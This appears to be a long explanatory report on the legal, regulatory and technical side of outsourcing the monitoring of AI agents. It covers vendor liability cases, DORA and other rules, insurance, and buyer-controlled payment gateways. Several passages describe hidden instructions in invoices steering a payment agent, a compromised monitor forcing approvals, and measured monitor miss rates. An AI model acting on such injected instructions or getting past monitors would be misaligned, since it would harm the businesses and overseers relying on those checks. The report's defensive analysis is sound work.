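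In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The article quotes her as pointing to Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

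Reports disagree about which side the ruling favoured. Reuters emphasised that much of the case could continue. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the claims the judge removed, which it lists as intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. It also quotes CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, who expects any remaining claims to be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars". That would be less than 2% of the $500 million, so almost all of the money depends on whether Delta can avoid the cap.

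A monitoring vendor would hardly be grossly negligent for missing one new kind of hidden instruction, but it might be if it sent every customer a rule that approves all payments without first testing the rule on even one fraudulent invoice.

### The claims against Trustwave

Trustwave faced two earlier lawsuits that bear on what a monitoring vendor owes. In March 2014 two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave over the theft of card data from Target, alleging that Trustwave had failed to notice the intruders. Trustwave's chief executive replied that the company had not monitored Target's network at all. Both banks withdrew their claims within about a week, before any court had considered whether a security firm owes a duty to its customer's banks. Target, which had bought the security services, later agreed to pay banks and credit unions about $39 million,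 as the wholesaler would have to pay its supplier.

Unlike the banks, the casino operator Affinity Gaming had a contract with Trustwave, which it hired in 2013 to investigate a theft of customers' card data. Affinity sued in December 2015, alleging that Trustwave had reported the breach contained but that a second security firm, Mandiant, later found it was not. Trustwave denied wrongdoing, and there seems to be no published finding on whether it was at fault.

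Affinity's evidence came from a second firm that examined the same systems. The wholesaler would need a similar outside review, because a vendor has little reason to investigate its own mistakes thoroughly.

| Lawsuit | Latest known result | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Gross negligence and other claims continue; the two sides were still gathering evidence in mid-2026 | Fault, causation and the cap |
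| Passengers against CrowdStrike | Dismissed in 2025 and again on appeal in May 2026 | Whether outsiders in other industries could succeed |
| Clorox against Cognizant | Most claims survived in March 2026 | Fault, causation and the cap |
| Two banks against Target and Trustwave | The banks withdrew in 2014 | Whether Trustwave owed them anything |
| Affinity Gaming against Trustwave | No published finding of fault known | Whether Trustwave's work fell short |

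The losses in the first and third rows are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to justify years of legal fees. A customer that lost $480,000 would rarely find it worth suing if its recovery were likely capped at $20,000. The lack of court decisions about monitoring vendors is therefore weak evidence that their monitors seldom fail. CrowdStrike has also offered settlements to some customers. It describes the amount as immaterial and expects its insurance to cover all of it.

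### The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective software. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. It should therefore cover a hosted monitor, but probably not advice from the vendor's human analysts.

The wholesaler gains almost nothing from this. Only natural persons can claim, so a company can't, and the directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

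- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so even a private person whose agent sent their savings to a fraudster would probably have no claim under it. A patient could claim if a hospital's agent changed a prescription and the monitor approved the wrong dose, and a family could claim if a household agent deleted their photographs.

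Under the directive, those people avoid several of the obstacles that the wholesaler faces. They have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the vendor refuses. If the technology makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The vendor can't cap its liability to the injured person by contract.

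A patient could also sue several companies for the whole loss, including the makers of the agent and of a monitor built into it. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The directive lets a small software maker agree in advance with the larger manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer won't pass the cost back. A start-up that supplies a monitor for a large platform would have good reason to ask for such an agreement.

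The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from December 9. The 1985 directive, which didn't clearly cover software, still governs older products unless someone modifies them substantially, and it is unclear which updates to a detector would count. Courts can presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could be one source of such rules, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents don't necessarily count as high-risk.

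### Insurance

The wholesaler's own insurance may pay much more than the vendor, if it covers this kind of loss. Cyber policies mainly cover the cost of dealing with an attack and the income lost while systems are down. Stolen money more often falls under crime insurance, but American courts have disagreed about when a fraud involving email counts as computer fraud.

The oil company Apache lost about $2.4 million after criminals phoned and then emailed to have a supplier's bank details changed. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that Apache's computer fraud insurance didn't apply, because the email was only one step in a deception that ended with employees authorising the payments. In 2018 the appeals court in New York ruled the other way for Medidata, a software company that had lost about $4.8 million after emails that appeared to come from its president. The wholesaler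 could argue that its case is closer to computer fraud than either, since the hidden text manipulated the software directly and deceived no employee. The insurer could reply that the wholesaler had authorised its agent to make payments. No court seems to have decided this.

Insurance can cover part of a customer's loss from a vendor's failure, as in United Airlines' claim over the CrowdStrike outage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes up to $200 million of cyber cover, split among several insurers, above the first $50 million of losses, which United had to bear. United puts its covered loss from the outage at $113.7 million, so the insurers' share would be about $63.7 million. United says seven insurers paid their full limits.

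The eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. The dispute is mainly over $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels and other compensation for stranded passengers. United argues that the law required these payments and that an addition to the policy covers them. Homesite asked a federal court in July 2026 to rule that it owes nothing. It argues that third parties have already fully compensated United (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*), so United would be paid twice (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). United has sued Homesite for breach of contract and bad faith.

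If Homesite's argument succeeds, a buyer that gets money from its vendor may receive less from its insurer, so the wholesaler could overstate its protection by adding the vendor's cap to its insurance limit. United's experience is also a poor guide for small firms, because a wholesaler would have a much smaller policy and its insurer might offer only limited cover for payments made through deception.

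An insurer that pays can usually take over the customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. In 2018 two insurers sued Trustwave to recover $30 million they had paid the card processor Heartland after a breach discovered in 2009. An insurer has more money for lawyers than the wholesaler has, but the same cap limits what it can recover.

### Should vendors bear more of the loss?

One argument for making vendors pay more is that a vendor sees attacks on many customers and chooses how thoroughly to test its detector, while each customer sees only the verdicts. The vendor can also spread the cost of a rare loss over all its customers, and a low cap on its liability gives it less reason to take care.

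Vendors can answer that the buyer decides how much is at stake. The wholesaler chose to let an agent pay $480,000 without a person's approval, and the vendor charges the same fee whether the limit is $500 or $500,000. The wholesaler can also prevent this fraud cheaply by phoning the supplier before paying into a new account.

Making vendors fully liable would raise prices, though perhaps by less than vendors suggest. If a vendor's mistakes gave the wholesaler a 1% chance each year of losing $480,000, covering that risk would cost $4,800 a year, about a quarter of the $20,000 fee, before the vendor's or insurer's margin. For a company that could lose $10 million at the same risk, it would cost $100,000 a year. If the vendor charged both the same, the wholesaler would be subsidising the larger company.

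Losses that hit many customers at once are harder for a vendor to cover. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers like the wholesaler and earns $20 million a year in fees. If one bad rule approves every payment for a day and 50 customers each lose $480,000, the vendor would owe $24 million, more than its yearly revenue. Without enough insurance, it might go bankrupt. A promise of full compensation would then be worth little, and all 1,000 customers would lose their monitor.

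The case for higher liability caps is therefore strongest for mistakes that only the vendor can prevent, such as releasing an untested rule or switching off a check that the buyer has paid for. These mistakes are also easier to prove than a general lack of effort, because the vendor's release records should show them. The buyer is better placed to bear losses caused by its own settings or by attacks that even a competent monitor would miss. An exception to the cap for gross negligence also makes the vendor liable for more, but only for the worst mistakes and often only after years in court.

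A large bank might negotiate a contract that makes the vendor cover losses from monitoring failures, and require the vendor to carry enough insurance to do so. A firm with 20 employees usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. It can still limit its loss by setting a maximum payment that its agent can make without a person's approval.

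## What do regulators require of companies that outsource a control?

A bank can pay a vendor to monitor its AI agents, but the bank remains responsible for its regulatory duties. If the monitor approves payments that break the law, the regulator will pursue the bank, which has to resolve any dispute with the vendor separately. Financial regulators in the EU, the US, the UK and Australia all apply this principle. They differ in how closely they require the bank to supervise its vendor, and in whether they can supervise the vendor themselves.

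The EU's rules are the most detailed. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its text, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), holds a firm that buys information and communication technology (ICT) services "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its legal obligations. The board bears ultimate responsibility, and its members must know enough about the technology to understand the risks. ICT services include almost any digital service that a supplier provides continuously, so a hosted monitor counts as one.

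A large German bank might use AI agents to release payments for its business customers and buy a hosted monitor to check each payment. DORA applies to that purchase from before the contract is signed until after it ends.

### Is the monitor critical?

DORA's stricter rules apply to services that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially harm the firm's finances or the continuity of its services. It also qualifies if stopping it, or performing it badly, would materially harm the firm's compliance with its licence or with financial law.

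Releasing payments clearly qualifies as a critical function. If the bank's agents fail closed, the monitor supports that function because payments stop when the monitor does. If they fail open, the monitor still seems to support it, even though payments continue without it, because the definition covers defective performance as well as interruption, and unchecked payments to fraudsters or people under sanctions may break the law.

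The same monitor would probably not be critical for an agent that answers employees' questions about holiday leave. The bank therefore has to classify each use of the monitor and review that classification when an agent's job changes. If the bank tries the monitor on the holiday agent and connects the payment agents a year later, the stricter rules apply from that point.

### What the supervisor has to know

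The bank must keep a register of all its ICT contracts, marking those that support critical or important functions. It must report new contracts to its supervisor once a year and hand over the full register on request. It must also tell the supervisor about any planned contract for a critical function, including the one with the monitoring vendor, before signing it.

The German banking association Bankenverband objected in its *Comments on Consultation on Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2023) that keeping the register up to date was a significant undertaking "without clarity on the benefit", especially because it covers all ICT services and not only the critical ones. Authorities have since used the registers, which they collected in April and May 2025, to identify the suppliers on which the financial sector depends most, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT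 third-party providers*. A supervisor could likewise use them to see that 40 banks rely on the same agent monitor, which none of those banks would know.

Before signing, the bank must examine the vendor, check for conflicts of interest and assess whether the contract would make it more dependent on one supplier. If its agents run in Copilot Studio, choosing Microsoft's own monitor, Defender, raises concerns about both conflicts of interest and dependence. DORA doesn't forbid this choice, but it requires the bank to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. The bank could argue that fewer payments go unmonitored when the monitor and the agents fail together than when the monitor fails alone.

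### What the contract must contain

For a critical function, the bank's contract has to cover, among other things:

- the countries where the vendor provides the service and stores the data
- how the bank gets its data back if the vendor goes bankrupt
- help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand
- precise performance targets, both quantitative and qualitative
- the vendor's cooperation in the bank's security tests.

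DORA doesn't say what the performance targets should measure. A contract with a monitoring vendor would apparently comply if it guaranteed 99.9% uptime and an answer within one second but set no target for the share of attacks the monitor catches. A bank that wants such a target has to negotiate one, such as a requirement that the monitor block an agreed share of the bank's own test attacks.

Some large banks must also undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. A vendor that supports a critical function has to take part. These tests could reveal more than a laboratory score, because the testers could put a hidden instruction in an invoice and follow it through the agent, the monitor and the payment system.

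The contract must also give the bank, its auditors and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the vendor. If an inspection would affect the rights of other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report. The bank decides how often to inspect, and for complex technology it must check that its auditors have the right skills. An auditor who knows data centres but not AI models could confirm that the vendor has physical security and backups without noticing that the vendor hasn't retrained its detector for a year.

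The right to inspect a vendor doesn't guarantee much insight. Liber (2026), in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*, points out that customers of hosted software often have limited visibility into a provider's security controls and dependencies, which makes it harder to assess risk meaningfully. A vendor has to report developments that might materially affect its service. Replacing the AI model behind a monitor's verdicts probably counts, but a routine update to its detection rules, which may change every day, probably doesn't, even though one faulty rule could cause the monitor to approve every payment.

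### The vendor's own suppliers

A monitoring vendor may rent its servers from a cloud company and its model from an AI lab. The bank's contract must state whether the vendor can subcontract services that support a critical function, and under what conditions. The bank also has to assess whether a long chain of suppliers would stop the bank or its supervisor from tracking the payments.

Under a supplementary EU regulation that took effect in July 2025, the vendor must notify the bank of important changes to these subcontractors, and the bank can object. A vendor that wanted to move its detector from one laboratory's model to another's would probably have to tell the bank first. That would protect the bank from an untested change, but it would also delay a switch to a better model.

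### Leaving the vendor

The bank must have an exit plan that lets it leave the vendor without disrupting its business, breaking the rules or worsening service to customers. It must identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the vendor keeps working while the bank moves to another vendor or brings the monitoring in-house.

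The plan must cover a decline in the quality of the vendor's service as well as the vendor's bankruptcy. The bank may not notice a decline in detection unless it keeps testing the monitor. It must also be able to end the contract after material changes that affect the service or the vendor's situation. A takeover such as F5's planned purchase of Zenity could count as such a change, though a change of owner alone might not.

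### When regulators supervise the vendor

DORA also lets the three European financial authorities directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. Before designating a supplier, they consider how badly its failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much critical functions depend on it, directly or through subcontractors, and how easily customers could replace it.

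ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these providers on November 18. The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. None of them specializes in monitoring AI agents. A start-up in that field would be hard to designate, because its customers could choose from about 20 other products. But the authorities assess a corporate group as a whole, so a monitor from a company already on the list, such as Microsoft's Defender, could come under scrutiny much sooner.

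AI laboratories may join the list. Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list, and there is no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in being supervised. DORA lets a supplier apply for designation, and a supplier that sells to cautious banks might want the status as a mark of quality.

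One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier and can demand documents, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. These recommendations can cover how the supplier releases updates, so an overseer could urge a designated monitoring vendor to send new detection rules to a few customers first. CrowdStrike adopted this precaution only after its faulty file had crashed millions of computers.

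The recommendations aren't binding, however. The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not one that rejects its advice. If a supplier rejects the advice, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of it. When the supplier monitors a bank's AI agents, that order could leave the agents idle or unmonitored, so a regulator would hesitate to give it.

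Another difficulty is that most of the big suppliers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. A designated supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or financial firms can no longer use it.

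### The same bank in New York, London or Sydney

American bank regulators issued joint guidance on outside suppliers in June 2023. It lists contract terms for a bank to consider but doesn't require them, so the bank could accept narrower audit rights if it can justify them to its examiners. A 1962 law also lets regulators examine many of a bank's service providers without designating them first. A separate rule requires such a provider to warn its bank customers about an incident that disrupts its service for four hours or more. The rule wouldn't require a warning about a three-hour outage at the monitoring vendor, so the bank should ask for earlier notice in its contract.

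US regulators have also begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether people still make key decisions and how the banks would shut the agents down, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). A bank that could stop its agents only by asking the monitoring vendor would have a poor answer to the last question.

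In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers to the financial sector, and regulators have had rules ready for them since January 2025. The rules for banks themselves matter more here, because a bank must set an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it can accept to an important service, and be able to stay within it. If the limit for payments is one day and the agents stop whenever the monitor is down, the bank needs a replacement monitor, or enough clerks to do the agents' work, within a day. Under DORA, firms also analyse impact tolerances, but the British rules require them to be able to stay within those limits.

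Australia's standard, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025. Unless a bank can justify a different view, the standard treats payments as a critical operation and suppliers of risk management or core technology as material. The bank would therefore have to justify treating its monitoring vendor as immaterial. It can generally report the contract up to 20 business days after signing, later than under DORA, but it has to notify the regulator before sending important work abroad. A bank with a foreign monitoring vendor should assume that it has to give this advance notice.

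| Place | What the bank would do differently from under DORA |
|---|---|
| United States | Justify its contract terms to examiners instead of following a compulsory list |
| United Kingdom | Fix a maximum disruption to payments and show that it can stay within it |
| Australia | Treat the vendor as material by default, and report before signing if important work goes abroad |

### Security vendors outside finance

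The wholesaler isn't a bank, so none of these rules apply to it. The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cyber security law, might apply if the wholesaler is at least medium-sized and sells food, since NIS2 covers food distribution. The wholesaler would then have to manage the security risks from its suppliers, but NIS2 specifies less about its contracts with them than DORA does.

NIS2 also regulates managed security service providers directly, and its definition includes firms that only help customers manage their cyber risks. A vendor whose analysts investigate held payments fits that description well. One that sells only automated verdicts may be closer to a cloud service, which NIS2 also covers. The directive warns that attackers target security providers, whose close ties to customers make them a particular risk, and it urges buyers to choose them with extra care.

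A vendor under NIS2 must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. EU rules from 2024 treat a complete outage of a managed security service as significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes. The vendor might therefore have to report a 43-minute outage even though it met a 99.9% uptime promise. The vendor must also tell customers where appropriate, but that duty is too vague for a buyer to rely on.

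NIS2 generally does not cover vendors with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, which exempts many start-ups, however important their customers' agents are. A bank that buys from one of these vendors still has to follow DORA, which takes precedence over NIS2 for financial firms. The bank may be the only party with a legal duty to examine the vendor's security.

The British government took a similar approach in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill brings medium and large managed service providers under the Information Commissioner, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reports. It also lets regulators designate smaller suppliers as critical. But it defines a managed service partly by the provider's access to its customers' systems. A vendor that only responds to requests from Copilot Studio might argue that it has no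 such access, but one that installs software on the customer's servers could not.

### Can a vendor's monitor be the human overseer?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and divides the work between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, recognise when it is going wrong, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

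The Act treats an agent that decides whether a person is creditworthy as high-risk, although it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk. The German bank would therefore need human overseers for an agent that assesses people for loans, but probably not for its payment agents.

The Act requires the overseer to be a natural person, so a vendor's automated check can't fill that role, but it can supply much of what that person needs, such as alerts, records and a way to stop the agent. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and the Act generally doesn't require someone to approve each action. If the bank's agent assessed 2,000 loan applications a day and the monitor held 30 of them, an employee with the power to overrule the agent could decide those 30. That would be a reasonable start, but the employee would never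 see applications the monitor had wrongly let through. Also reviewing 20 of the other 1,970, chosen at random, would give the employee some idea of what the monitor misses.

The Act doesn't explicitly require the deployer to employ the overseers, so the vendor's analysts could perhaps oversee the system. They would need authority to reverse the bank's lending decisions, which few banks would give to an outsider, and the bank would remain responsible for assigning oversight to competent people. If the monitor is part of a high-risk system, its vendor must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

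None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they take effect in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

### Do the rules leave banks less dependent?

DORA requires a workable exit, but banks say they could rarely exit easily. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and analyses their outsourcing contracts each year. Its *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82% of critical functions outsourced to companies outside the banking group were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to take back in-house, which left banks without an easy exit from about 78% of these arrangements.

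Slides from the ECB (2025) show how the 82% breaks down.

| Could another supplier take over? | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| With difficulty | 67.2% | 73.7% |
| Not at all | 12.5% | 8.6% |

Although the total rose, the share that banks considered impossible to replace fell by nearly a third. "Difficult" also covers a wide range, from six months of inconvenience to several years of severe disruption. The banks made these judgements themselves. The chart in the ECB's article measures the share of spending, not the number of contracts, so a few very large cloud or payment contracts may account for much of the 82%.

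The figure is also a poor test of DORA because it describes the end of 2023, a year before the act applied. Banks were already expected to have exit plans under older European guidelines, but the figure suggests that those guidelines had not made it easy to leave a provider. A hosted monitor should be easier to replace than a bank's core systems while there are 20 competing products and the interface is simple. Replacing it will get harder as the bank adds rules, exceptions and years of records in one vendor's format.

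Banks didn't always follow the older rules either. In February 2024 the ECB reported that more than 10% of contracts for critical functions broke them. Banks had not audited 60% of those contracts in the previous three years, and had not properly assessed the risks of 20%. Banks assessed their own compliance (ECB slides, 2024), so the true share of non-compliant contracts may have been higher.

DORA's first year of incident reports can't show whether strict vendor rules reduce incidents, because there are no comparable figures from before the act. There also doesn't seem to be a study comparing firms under strict vendor rules with similar firms under looser ones.

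### Whom regulators have fined

Past penalties show that regulators do hold the bank responsible. On Christmas Eve 2015, a technical failure at a card processor left 3,367 customers of the British bank Raphaels unable to use their cards for more than eight hours. The processor authorised transactions, so its failure resembled an outage at a monitoring vendor whose customers block their agents' actions when the monitor is down. In 2019 regulators fined the bank, not the processor, £1.89 million. The bank had not properly understood how the processor would keep working, or recover, after a failure.

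TSB, another British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. The company running the migration belonged to the same banking group, but regulators still expected TSB to supervise it. They fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, partly for managing its outsourcing poorly. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 personally. A manager who approves a monitoring vendor might face a similar penalty.

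In 2020, a US regulator fined Morgan Stanley $60 million for not properly supervising a company it had hired to dispose of equipment when it closed two data centres. The equipment held customers' data.

These penalties came about three to five years after the failures. They may have made other banks more careful, but they came too late to help the customers affected. All three followed failures that someone could see and investigate. A monitor that misses a few more frauds each month might never attract a regulator's attention. No regulator appears to have publicly fined a company under DORA for poorly supervising an agent-monitoring vendor.

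### Do the rules favour large vendors?

A vendor has to write compliant contracts, prepare for inspections, document its subcontractors and test its recovery plans. Much of this work costs about the same whether the vendor has ten bank customers or 300. If it costs €300,000 a year, the smaller vendor must recover €30,000 from each bank and the larger one €1,000. Rules meant to reduce dependence on a few suppliers could therefore push banks towards those same suppliers. The ECB found that half of what banks spend on critical outside contracts already goes to 30 providers.

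Designation could add to the advantage if banks treat it as an endorsement, which may be one reason AI companies have expressed interest in being designated. A bank's purchasing department will also find it easier to defend choosing a well-known supplier than a start-up, regardless of which detects more.

DORA reduces the problem somewhat. Its requirements are proportionate to a firm's size and risk, and banks can pool their auditors instead of each sending a team. Banks must also consider concentration, which gives them a documented reason to choose a smaller vendor. The full set of contract terms applies only to critical functions, so a start-up can begin by monitoring agents that do less important work. In October 2026, the European Commission discussed with firms how DORA works in practice, and *EU assesses crypto and cyber resilience laws amid calls for improvement* (The Brussels Times,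 2026) reports calls to make it more practical.

Some of the costs also pay for things that a buyer should want from any vendor. If a start-up can't explain how it would recover its service or return a bank's data, the bank is right not to let it control payments. The rules are harder to defend where they require paperwork that neither side uses, and the bank could ask regulators for simpler standard contracts in those cases. Once a start-up meets the requirements, it may be easier to supervise than a large vendor. A bank that supplies a tenth of the start-up's revenue can probably get an engineer there to explain a missed attack, but might get only a standard audit report from Microsoft.

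## How can a buyer keep control of a monitor that it does not run?

The wholesaler can have a vendor judge its agent's payments and still decide for itself whether to send them. To do that, it needs to own the program that sends payments to the bank, the limits on what that program may send, the record of what happened, and a way to stop the agent. The vendor's verdict is then advice that can delay a payment but can't override the wholesaler's limits.

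### A gateway that holds the bank login

If the agent or its platform holds the login to the bank, only the monitor stands between a hidden instruction and the money. The wholesaler can instead give the login to a small program of its own, a payment gateway. The agent can ask the gateway for a payment but can't make one. For each request, the gateway:

1. writes the request to the wholesaler's log
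2. checks it against the wholesaler's own rules, and sends it to a clerk if it breaks one
3. asks the vendor for a verdict
4. pays if the answer is "allow", and otherwise holds the payment for a clerk
5. logs the verdict and the bank's reply.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) is an open standard for the messages between a program that enforces decisions and a service that makes them. Each request names who wants to act, the action and its target, and can include further context. The service answers yes or no, and "no" means that the action must not go ahead. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the standard in January (*Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). It covers access control in general, so a buyer has to ask each monitoring vendor whether it supports the format. The buyer can switch between vendors that do without rebuilding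 its gateway.

The wholesaler has to maintain the gateway, and payments stop if it breaks. The gateway can also check only what passes through it. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) points out that agents inside Salesforce, Slack or Microsoft 365 can read and change records there without sending anything through the buyer's gateway. If an agent copies a confidential file from one Microsoft folder to another, for example, the buyer depends on Microsoft's permissions and whatever monitoring Microsoft allows. Payments are easier to control, because the money has to leave through the bank wherever the agent runs.

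### Limits that no verdict can override

The wholesaler might give its gateway these rules:

- It pays only accounts on an approved list, which the agent can't change.
- A person adds or changes an account only after phoning the supplier on a number the wholesaler already had.
- A person approves any payment above $5,000, and any payment that would take a supplier's total for the day above $10,000.
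- It pays each invoice number once.

The daily total catches an agent that splits a large payment into small ones. The rules don't depend on recognising an attack, so a new kind of hidden instruction is no more likely to get past them than an old one.

Government agencies give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions and constraints that agents can't override. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying invoices doesn't fit that description, so a cautious wholesaler would let the agent prepare payments but have a person release all of them.

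Rules that require human approval can interrupt harmless work too often if they are too broad. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how fully someone can reverse them. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks to see when a rule based on these classes would have required approval. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, but in 11 of those only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run.

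If the wholesaler's agent needed that many approvals for each of its 10,000 monthly payments, clerks would get nearly 16,000 requests a month. At $2 each, these would cost about $31,500, and the clerks would probably stop reading them carefully. This is only a rough indication, because the recorded runs all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing benchmark tasks. But it supports limiting approval to the few actions that matter most. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) classes executing a payment as irreversible and drafting something for a person as fully reversible. If the wholesaler's rules sent 3% of payments to a clerk, the checks would cost about $600 a month, plus the phone calls.

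### The log and the off switch

The wholesaler should keep the gateway's log where neither the agent nor the vendor can change it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and, according to TechInformed, having a person review any request to delete them. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, which makes later changes to earlier entries detectable. To detect deletions from the end of the log, the wholesaler also has to keep the latest fingerprint elsewhere, for instance in a daily email to its accountant. With its own log, the wholesaler can prove what it asked the vendor and what the vendor replied, even if the vendor has deleted its copy. The log also contains bank details and prices, so the wholesaler has to protect it.

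Someone in accounts stops the agent by disabling the gateway's bank login. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* also calls for kill switches and ways to restore the last safe state. Vendors sell kill switches too. According to Agent Security Index, CrowdStrike added one in November 2026 that cuts off access to chosen AI models. That could help stop an agent that has gone wrong, but a buyer shouldn't rely on it alone, because it might not work when the vendor is down or compromised. The wholesaler can test its own switch by disconnecting the vendor and then trying the switch. Clerks also need to know how to pay invoices by hand.

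### When the vendor is down, wrong or compromised

With the gateway in place, a failure at the vendor has limited effects.

| The vendor's monitor | Payment within the limits to an approved account | Payment to a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | Goes out if the monitor allows it | Waits for a phone call |
| Is down | Waits for a clerk | Waits for a phone call |
| Wrongly allows everything | Goes out | Waits for a phone call |
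| Wrongly blocks everything | Waits for a clerk | Waits for a phone call |

An attacker who controls the vendor can choose between the last two rows for each payment. The attacker could send an invoice with a hidden instruction and force an "allow", making the wholesaler overpay a real supplier by up to $10,000 a day. The wholesaler can usually get the money back and the attacker gains nothing, unless the attacker is the supplier or has persuaded a clerk to approve a false account.

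Blocking every payment does more damage. The wholesaler makes about 450 payments each working day, so checking them all by hand would cost about $900 a day. A manager could let the gateway use only its own rules for payments under, say, $500 until the vendor recovers. The gateway should raise an alarm when the share of blocked payments jumps.

The gateway does nothing for data that the vendor already holds.

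### Less data and less access

A buyer with its own gateway can choose what the monitor receives, though Copilot Studio doesn't offer that choice. To judge a payment, the vendor might need the amount, the date the supplier's account last changed and a code in place of the supplier's name, but probably not the agent's whole conversation.

Withholding data from the vendor weakens detection, because the vendor can't find a hidden instruction in an invoice it never sees. The wholesaler could run a free detector such as PIGuard on the invoice and send the vendor only the result, but it would then have to keep the detector up to date. The wholesaler can't take back data it has already sent, so the contract should also limit how long the vendor keeps that data.

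A vendor that only answers requests from the gateway needs no login to the wholesaler's systems. If the vendor's analysts have to investigate a held payment, the wholesaler can give them a read-only account that expires after an hour. An intruder who steals that login can read a few records for a short time. Expiry does not protect against an intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems and can request a new login as the vendor would. The ConnectWise attackers needed only hours, so a credential that expired every day might not have stopped them. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage however long the credential lasted.

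Someone at the wholesaler has to open these accounts, which slows investigations at night. Someone also has to review the vendor's permissions every few months. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that checks a procurement agent's broad permissions only when it sets the agent up. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent's actions.

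### New rules in stages

A faulty detection rule does less harm if it is applied to only a few payments at first. If the vendor can run two versions of the monitor at once, the wholesaler could send payments under $500 to the new version for a day and the rest to the old one. Larger payments would then be protected against the newest tricks a day late, so the wholesaler might have urgent rules applied to all payments immediately.

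Not every vendor will offer two versions, but vendors should at least state the detector version and the AI model behind it with each verdict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several AI models as monitors on 1,119 agent actions, including 560 that they should have blocked. A newer version of Claude Sonnet missed 95 of the 560, while an older version missed 21 in one round of tests and 38 in another. The model can also change without warning. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus for 112 batches of questions, but an older version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model.

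### Tests with known answers

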